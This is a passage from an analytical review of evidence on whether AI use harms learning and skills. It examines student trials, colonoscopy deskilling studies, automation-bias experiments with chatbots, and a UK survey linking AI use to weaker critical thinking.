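Most researchers in this area suspect that AI harms learning when it does the learner's thinking and helps when it supports that thinking. The comparisons people usually cite for this come from Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Contractor and Reyes, but their learners all chose how to use the AI. None of the trials that Fan reviews randomly assigned how the learner and the AI divided the work (A).

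The next best method is to randomly assign the type of assistance (Z). Four trials in Contractor and Reyes's collection each compared a freer version of AI with a more guided or restricted one and with no AI. The table shows each version's effect, in standard deviations, on a later test taken without AI.

| Students and subject | Guidance or restriction | Freer AI | Guided or restricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
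| Turkish high school, mathematics | Hints, with correct solutions supplied | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Munich university, programming | Tutor that supports students' own attempts | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Berlin university, economics | No AI for the first ten minutes | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | A framework for writing prompts | 0.09 | 0.86 |

Guidance seems to have helped in two of the trials but not in the other two. The engineering trial had only 95 students across three groups, so its very large effect is probably an overestimate. In Munich, both kinds of AI helped students with the exercise, but neither noticeably affected what they learned. The Berlin result doesn't fit well with the popular advice to try by yourself before turning to AI, since students who had to read alone for ten minutes gained less than those who had the AI throughout. But the restricted group's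 gain wasn't statistically significant, and reading a textbook is not the same as attempting a problem.

Restrictions are therefore not reliably good. It probably matters more whether learners still do the work that the test will measure. Fan describes a trial by a different Kumar and colleagues (2026), in which 968 adults practised responding to people with empathy while an AI assessed and coached them. The AI never took over the practice, and participants improved by about 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Across their collection, Contractor and Reyes also see losses mostly where AI could do the practice and gains mostly where it acted as a coach.

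This explanation fits the results well, but researchers arrived at it after seeing them, and the trials also differ in age group, subject and length. Fan suggests a direct test. Researchers could give everyone the same AI, randomly assign different instructions for using it, and check the transcripts to see how each person used it.

### When students decide how long to study

Another reason to be careful with the encouraging trials is that the Middlebury students had a fixed period for studying and little else to do during it, so those with AI worked for as long as those without. Contractor and Reyes point out that their result is about learning per minute, and that many students outside a laboratory use AI to save time.

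The session raised the control group's scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added another 0.27, or about a quarter more learning in the same time. If learning were proportional to time, a student with AI could learn as much as a classmate without it in roughly 20% less time, but would learn considerably less than that classmate if they cut their study time by half.

Data from ordinary schoolwork suggest that some students are spending less time on their work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper by Rismanchian and colleagues, used 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on problems that AI can easily solve after ChatGPT came out. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised ones. A general decline in ability would have lowered both results, so AI use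 is a likelier explanation. "This cognitive surrender might be going on in writing, science, everything," Rismanchian said, according to FutureEd, though the paper is about mathematics.

The longest study followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) reports that Strömberg and colleagues found higher homework scores after students adopted AI, but lower scores in closed-book exams and later in entrance exams. According to Contractor and Reyes, the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and with unusually high marks, which suggests that AI was doing it for them. The study was not a randomised trial, and its estimates assume that students who took up AI would otherwise have kept pace with those who had not yet done so. If students tend to start using AI when they are already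 losing interest in school, some of the fall in their exam scores would have happened anyway.

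## Do professionals lose skills to AI?

Students who copy answers from AI may never acquire a skill, while experienced doctors could lose skills they already have. According to Nature's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a 2026 survey of US health-care workers worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence that this has started to happen comes from a study of colonoscopies.

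### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tracked this rate at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021.

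From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, as part of a separate randomised trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

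People often misreport these results. A fall of 6%, as it is sometimes described, would have taken the rate only to 26.7%. Fortune (2025) wrote that the doctors did worse after having the tools taken away, but they were still using AI on other days. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, but this comparison is an observational before-and-after study with no control group.

### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

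Much besides the AI changed that winter. Zhou's major concern in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) is that the two periods involved different patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the decline remained. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they couldn't adjust for those patients' reasons.

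Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. That is possible, but the extra patients took the places of screening patients, so the doctors may not have been busier overall. More likely, the patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas to find.

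In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI looks good in randomised trials partly because it has made the doctors in the comparison group worse. But detection would also have fallen both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the difference between the two rates could be chance.

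Critics also object that other outcomes didn't significantly decline, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The objection does hold for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, whose number barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Perhaps the doctors became worse only at spotting small growths, in which case the loss would matter less to patients.

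Also, no one recorded withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they pulled the camera out. A doctor who hurries will see less, so if the doctors hurried when the AI was off, they may have been making less effort without having lost any ability. Osmani argued that three months is a very short time for someone with 27 years' experience to lose a skill, and that the doctors may just have changed their habits.

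The decline was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the group of 19 doctors, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a drop small enough to be chance. If all the doctors had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period, and the women account for roughly two-thirds of that shortfall. The women's starting rate was unusually high, and such rates tend to fall when measured again. Budzyń and colleagues raise this explanation for a similar pattern among the four centres.

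The journal later printed several letters about the study. One by Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, shares the study's main title. It argues that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may sensibly focus on other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the skills needed to work without AI disappear. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials to test whether the effect is real. They don't discuss the patients or the withdrawal times, both of which the original paper had listed as limitations.

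### What happened in Norway and Japan

Another study Mori worked on, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tracked 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

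| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. Of the six experienced doctors, three found fewer polyps than at the start and three found more.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is still within the margin of error, and that would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which are probably the easiest to miss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

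If they are right, "deskilling" is the wrong word. A doctor who recovers within a few months probably never lost the ability to find adenomas and was just looking less carefully. Two experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite fit this explanation. In one, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI helped find polyps. In the other, people reading mammograms (X-rays of the breast) detected less when they expected AI support. Both experiments describe people who had AI or expected to have it, and neither shows that they had lost the skill.

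The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre for three years after it installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

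Okumura had matched the patients seen with and without AI on their recorded characteristics, but the match wasn't perfect. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, because cancers that large are hard to miss with or without AI. The same kind of hidden difference could explain the Polish result, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of these comparisons.

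The Polish and Japanese studies also share a gap. In both, doctors still did many colonoscopies without AI, so they kept practising. Many doctors now get much less practice without AI. In a survey of 124 endoscopists at US veterans' hospitals, about three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about over-reliance, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. If skills fade for lack of practice, the decline should show in doctors who use AI this often.

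### Which skills do pilots lose?

Pilots have used automation for much longer than doctors, and research on them suggests that some skills fade faster than others. According to Margondai and colleagues, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but weakened the thinking skills that go with flying, such as keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Pilots' minds also wandered more.

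In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 paper by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. This may be compatible with the finding that hand-flying skills were "largely intact", since that phrase leaves room for some decline.

If Casner's result carries over to medicine, a colonoscopist's handling of the instrument should be fairly safe, but their vigilance less so. AI that proposes diagnoses and treatments would be a bigger worry, because it takes over the kind of thinking in which the pilots had slipped. This is an argument from analogy, though, and doesn't show how quickly a doctor's judgement would fade or how much practice would preserve it.

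### Better results, untested skills

None of this means that patients are worse off when doctors use AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the mammograms without it, and false alarms were no more common.

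Those figures describe radiologists working with AI. The combined results could be better even if the radiologists were getting steadily worse at reading mammograms alone. Detecting such a decline would require testing the same radiologists without AI, before they started using it and again after a year or two.

The same is true of the largest study of AI in colonoscopy, which covered more than 334,000 procedures and compared 42 US veterans' facilities that had the software with 97 that didn't (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Detection improved among doctors of every skill level. But at Zhou's own hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using it.

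As long as the AI is working, what matters to a patient is how well the doctor and the AI perform together. The doctor's unaided skill becomes important when the software fails or a cyber-attack shuts it down, as the computer scientist Catherine Menon told the Science Media Centre. It also matters when the AI is running normally but misses something, because only the doctor could then notice.

There is even less evidence about unaided skill outside medicine. Margondai and colleagues found no causal evidence so far of deskilling among software engineers, only industry data about their work and engineers' self-reports. Data on finished code can't separate the engineer's ability from the AI's. Shen and Tamkin's programmers and Wiles's consultants were new to their assigned tasks, so those experiments can't show a loss of existing skill.

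### Trainees who never learn

For doctors still in training, the worry is never-skilling, or failing to develop skills in the first place. *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (Ke and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) discusses this risk. According to Cottingham (2026), Ke and colleagues expect that trainees who are given the answers won't build up their own clinical reasoning, won't learn when to trust the AI and when to check it, and will get out of the habit of monitoring their own thinking and noticing when they are unsure. OnlineMedEd, a company that sells medical courses, says Ke and colleagues call the result "false proficiency", meaning that the trainee looks competent until the AI is unavailable.

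BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites a study of more than 42 million US emergency visits for chest pain. Only 5.1% of patients had acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and more than half had a problem unrelated to the heart. A doctor therefore has to start by listing several possible causes, which is called a differential diagnosis. If AI drafts that list every time, trainees practise checking it but not writing it themselves.

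A doctor who has never had to come up with causes unprompted may struggle to notice when a list leaves one out, which is the most dangerous mistake a list of causes can have. This would matter even if checking lists became most of the job.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* explains that Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners becomes useless or even distracting once they know the subject. Taken alone, this effect suggests that beginners need guidance most. It supports keeping AI away from trainees only if the AI replaces their reasoning. But a system that asked questions and commented on a trainee's own diagnosis might help them. The trials with students also suggest that this difference matters, since the losses were mostly in cases where AI could do the practice for them.

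There is no direct evidence yet that never-skilling is happening to doctors. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls it a risk model and a research agenda, not a proven phenomenon. Most trials with trainees can't show whether it is happening, because they measure performance with AI switched on. For example, the main outcomes in a 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, all compare detection rates in colonoscopies with AI against those in standard ones. They don't include a later test of trainees who had learned with AI.

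The seven less experienced doctors in Norway did no worse without AI at the end of the study than at the start. But about 17 months had passed on average, and they might have been expected to improve because they had done many more colonoscopies in that time. Their detection rate did rise, from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mostly because the doctors with higher rates did a larger share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the rise almost disappeared. The doctors may have had little left to learn, since they were already finding more polyps than their experienced colleagues, or AI may have held them back. The study couldn't show which, because it had no comparison group of similar doctors who never had AI.

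*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees said they already used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal teaching about it. Trainees may not notice if they are falling behind. In another study the paper describes, 157 first-year medical students took a history from a simulated patient and carried out an examination, and at least 95% overestimated how well they had done.

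## Does AI advice weaken judgement?

Doctors who work with AI can correct its mistakes only if they notice them, and people who use automated aids often miss such mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes it as trusting a system completely without checking the outcome. A driver might follow the satnav past a "road closed" sign, or an endoscopist might overlook a growth because the software didn't mark it.

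Chatbots seem to influence people much more than human advisers do, at least in recent experiments. People typically move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's view, according to research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026).

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

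In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. People with access to the chatbot could use it as much or as little as they liked, and consulted it on just over half the puzzles.

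People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Good advice raised accuracy by 25 points and bad advice lowered it by 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When they consulted the chatbot, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

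The 80% figure can mislead, because the wrong advice was always the answer that people tend to think of anyway. Many of those who accepted it would probably have given it without help. If people were as good at the puzzles they asked about as at the others, they would have solved about 46% of them alone. With wrong advice they solved at most 20%. On that assumption, wrong advice prevented a right answer about a quarter of the time, which is still a large effect. Because people answered only once, after any consultation, the experiment can't show whether they abandoned a right answer or never looked for one.

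The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their overall confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those who didn't, but their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about 5 points higher. Trattner warns against reading such ratings as probabilities, so a rating of 77 doesn't necessarily mean that someone expected to get 77% of the puzzles right. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a rating after every puzzle, and people were about as confident when the chatbot's answer was wrong as when it was right. This comparison doesn't require treating the ratings as probabilities.

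### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and used an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always answered the questions incorrectly. Participants could always decline to answer.

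In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money by giving some participants 10 cents for each right answer, taking away 10 cents for each wrong one and giving nothing for declining. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

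| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer (no AI / AI) | Answered correctly (no AI / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI advice gave about a third as many right answers as people without it, or roughly one fewer per person. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that some people must therefore have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

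The drop in "I don't know" answers is harder to interpret. The researchers counted blank responses and random typing as declining to answer, and the basic pay was only 30 pence. A bored participant who would have left a question blank could copy the AI's answer with little more effort, so some of the drop may have had nothing to do with what people thought they knew. The rate of declining without AI also varied a lot between experiments and was lowest in the third, possibly because asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess.

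In that experiment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues connect this to earlier research by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. But the film experiment asked people how confident they were in their answers, and it makes sense to be more confident in an answer from a source you trust. The result doesn't show that people thought they knew more about films.

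### Was it unreasonable to trust the AI?

It is often sensible to follow an assistant that is usually right. In both studies, the researchers had arranged for the assistant to be wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because their AI was unreliable, sensible delegation can't explain why people deferred to it. But whether trust is sensible depends on what people can know about the source at the time. Participants didn't know which model they were consulting and got no feedback on its answers. Anyone who assumed it was as good as a leading chatbot would have expected it to do fairly well, because GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often got these questions right, although all three failed on the hardest.

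Given what they believed, people may also have been right to stop saying "I don't know". When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering makes money on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100. If that was roughly how likely they thought they were to be right, they should have answered. Their mistake was to believe the AI. At the averages in the fourth experiment, the payment rule would have cost someone with AI about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

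Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their own results support this. Their chatbot was right about half the time, while people working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Someone who copied every answer would therefore have done slightly better than the average person working alone. If people responded to each piece of advice as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy with a chatbot that was right a proportion r of the time would be

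accuracy = 31.5% + 39.5% × r.

A chatbot would have raised people's overall scores above the 45.8% they managed alone as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. GPT-4o did as badly as it did only because of secret instructions, so an ordinary chatbot would almost certainly help people with puzzles like these.

People still accepted wrong answers nearly as readily as right ones, even though a few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. The colour of a cartoon turtle is much harder to check without the film, so the puzzles are better evidence that people fail to scrutinise what an AI tells them.

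### What money and feedback change

People don't seem to defer to AI only because they judge it to be the better source, since paying them to be right made a difference. In Marcoccia and colleagues' fourth experiment, people with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. In the fifth, where everyone in the AI groups saw the advice, money doubled the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. Money made no difference to people without AI in either experiment, so it wasn't just improving their memory for films. Some people with AI evidently could have given better answers than they did when nothing was at stake.

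Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, but that AI would weaken this effect. In the fourth experiment, money raised the rate of declining by about 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. That difference could easily be chance, so the results didn't support the prediction about AI. People with AI still declined far less than people without it.

Shaw and Nave found a larger response in their third experiment, which combined payment with feedback. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. Each participant also did one puzzle, at a random point, without access to the chatbot. The table shows the share of puzzles solved.

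| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | All puzzles with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

With payment and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers, up from 20%. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92%, up from 88%), so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers.

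They also got better at solving puzzles alone, so wrong advice now left them 19 points below their unaided score, compared with 12 points for people without payment or feedback. On average, the chatbot no longer helped them. The unaided scores are rough because they come from one puzzle per person, but the pattern makes sense, because a chatbot has to be more accurate to be worth following when people are prepared to think harder.

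In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate with or without AI. It didn't noticeably change how often they accepted wrong advice, which was 72% with the limit and 75% without it.

The third experiment combined payment and feedback, so it can't show which of them mattered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when feedback gave people the right answers, they adjusted how much they relied on an AI to match how reliable it had been. But if they had been unsure of their own answer, an AI that gave bad advice still persuaded them 61% of the time. Its influence fell to about the level of chance only when people had started out very confident and the feedback showed that the AI was consistently unhelpful.

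This fits older research, which Shaw and Nave cite, in which people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Outside the laboratory, people often get no such feedback. Someone who lets a chatbot choose between two jobs will never find out how the other job would have gone. Accountability may help even without feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids.

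### Do these results require a "System 3"?

Psychologists often distinguish between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning done by an AI. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in today's decisions as the other two. In their theory, a person who offloads uses the AI's output as material for their own reasoning, while a person who surrenders adopts it with minimal thought. They also describe an "autopilot" route, in which the person takes the AI's answer without thinking about the question at all.

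The distinction between offloading and surrender is useful, but Shaw and Nave's measure of it doesn't show whether people scrutinised the chatbot's answers. When people consulted the chatbot on a puzzle and received a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted accepting it as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73% of these cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the remaining 7%, people rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong. The measure would count someone who checked the chatbot's explanation carefully but missed the error as surrendering, and would leave out someone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation.

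Simpler theories predict the same behaviour. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a long-standing view that people tend to rely on a machine when they trust it more than themselves. Shaw and Nave's data fit this view, since people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) treats handing a problem to AI as a new System 1 habit that trust strengthens, which explains quick, uncritical deference using only Systems 1 and 2.

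Shaw and Nave argue that their third experiment helps to distinguish surrender from a rule of thumb based on how accurate the AI seems, because feedback should weaken such a rule. Feedback did weaken deference considerably, though some remained. But people had learned that the chatbot was right about half the time, which gave them no reason to ignore it completely, so the experiment doesn't favour System 3 over the simpler theories. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also found that feedback affected people's use of plain, fixed hints in the same way as their use of conversations with an AI, so at least this response to feedback isn't specific to chatbots.

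A third system would also inherit any problems with the first two. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that critical assumptions of the two-system models are poorly conceived. In a rival extension called System 0, AI filters the options and information that people see before they start deliberating. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) finds this a useful way to think about AI but says that it still lacks direct empirical validation. For now, "System 3" is best understood as a name for where an answer came from. The data show that people trust AI too indiscriminately, which can be explained without a new kind of cognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such trust as miscalibrated.

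### Judgement after the AI is gone

These experiments mostly measure how well people judge while AI is available. Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments also give a little evidence of how people judge without it, because the chatbot was unavailable for one puzzle in each. With no time limit, payment or feedback, people solved 47% of these puzzles in the second experiment and 42% in the third. People in the first experiment who never had the chatbot solved 46%. These results don't clearly show that having AI for some puzzles made people worse at the others, but the samples were different, and some people reached the unaided puzzle before they had used the chatbot much.

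Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for longer. Of the 105 adults they recruited, 67 completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. In each session, people judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web, judged them again, and finally judged new items alone. The researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so people had good reason to trust this assistant, unlike the other two.

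The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 points on average. People changed their answer in 81% of the conversations they started with the wrong one, and kept it in 99% of those they started with the right one. But when they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from mistaking fake items for real ones.

People often cite results like this as evidence of lost skill, but Rani and colleagues had no comparison group that did the same task without AI. Participants may have become bored by the third session, or tired after discussing each item for up to nine rounds. The study used only 49 items, so the later ones may also have been harder.

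People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they had talked to the chatbot that day, is a better measure of lasting change. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the result is consistent with either a serious loss or no loss. Rani and colleagues suggest that people partly recovered between sessions, which would point to tiredness or short-lived dependence more than to a lasting loss of judgement.

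There is also little sign that people learned much from a month of good advice, though some thought they had. Rani and colleagues classed 27% of participants as initial sceptics who came to trust the AI, and several of them said it had taught them to spot false information. Another participant said of the AI's source-checking, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process." The paper uses this participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence, so its groupings are only loosely reliable.

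Trattner describes an earlier experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's decisions while they had it, with no detectable loss of skill or learning afterwards. In his own study, 552 adults practised judging health claims, and 474 of them returned about eight days later to judge new ones without AI answers. People who had seen the evidence before the AI's verdict did no better than those who had seen the verdict first. Every group had practised judging claims, so the study can't show whether using AI left anyone with worse judgement than doing nothing would have.

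## Do heavy AI users think less critically in general?

The experiments with puzzles, film trivia and news items tested people on one kind of question at a time, mostly in a single session. People who believe that AI weakens thinking in general usually cite other studies. Most are surveys of everyday habits, and one recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays.

### A survey of 666 people in Britain

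*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) makes the broadest claim of the surveys. It analysed 666 responses to a questionnaire advertised on social media in the UK. People who said they used AI more often scored lower on critical thinking and higher on cognitive offloading. Those aged 17 to 25 relied on AI more than older people and scored lower on critical thinking.

The sample was very different from the British public, since 48% of respondents had a doctorate and 22% worked in top management. The strength of the association is also unclear, because the paper contains two conflicting sets of correlations.

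| | Correlation matrix | Summary of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

The weaker correlation between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49, is more believable than −0.68. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is 24% for −0.49 and 46% for −0.68. Gerlich also predicted critical thinking from AI use and seven other terms combined, which accounted for 24%. Adding predictors can't reduce that share, so −0.68 can't describe the same scores. A more flexible model accounted for 37% of the variation among the people it was fitted to, but only about 12% in cross-validation, which tests a model on people it wasn't fitted to.

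In *Correction* (2025), Gerlich replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The new table covers how often people do things that need deep thought, such as reading books or debating. But its education figures still match those in the other table, which is supposed to cover critical thinking, so one of the two is probably mislabelled. The critical-thinking table is also meant to show the effect of AI use but has no row for it. In the corrected table, education accounts for more than 80% of the variation in people's answers, which is extraordinarily high for a survey question. These figures need checking against the raw data, which Gerlich offers to share on request.

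Accounts differ on whether Gerlich tested people's critical thinking or had them rate it themselves. The paper describes the scores as both "self-reported and assessed" and refers to the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test with 25 multiple-choice questions and 25 that require written answers. But all eight critical thinking questions in the questionnaire printed at the end are self-ratings, such as how often people compare sources and how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. None of them involves finding a flaw in an argument, and someone who wrongly believed they could always spot fake news would have scored higher for it.

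The overlap between the questions could also create a correlation by itself. Four of the eight ask about information from AI tools, such as whether the respondent questions its assumptions. People who distrust AI probably question it more and use it less, even if using it has no effect on how they think. One of the offloading questions asks how likely people are to look up an answer online instead of working it out, which is close to asking whether they think for themselves. None of the offloading questions mentions chatbots, and the main question about AI use gives virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples.

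Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants, and several worried that they were losing the ability to think things through. They may be right, but people can't easily compare how they think now with how they thought a few years ago.

### What could explain the correlation?

Even if heavy AI users are worse at critical thinking, AI may not be the cause. As with any correlational survey, the results could also arise because weaker thinkers use AI more or because a third factor affects both.

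There is some support for all three explanations. Randomised trials have found that people who get answers from AI can end up worse at a task than people who practised it alone, so lost practice is a plausible cause, at least for particular skills. Reverse causation is also plausible, because in Maier and colleagues' experiment with fractions, people who got less enjoyment from hard thinking asked for complete answers more often. Education could be a third factor, since Gerlich's more educated respondents used AI less and rated their critical thinking higher. But it doesn't explain much of the association, because adjusting for it, using the correlations in Gerlich's matrix, only weakens the correlation from −0.49 to about −0.42. There could be many other factors that Gerlich didn't measure.

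Gerlich tried to go further with a mediation analysis, which splits an association into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Here the intermediate variable was offloading. The analysis estimates how much offloading rises with AI use, then how much critical thinking falls with offloading among people who use AI equally often, and multiplies the two. Each extra point of AI use went with a fall of 0.42 points in critical thinking, which divides as follows:

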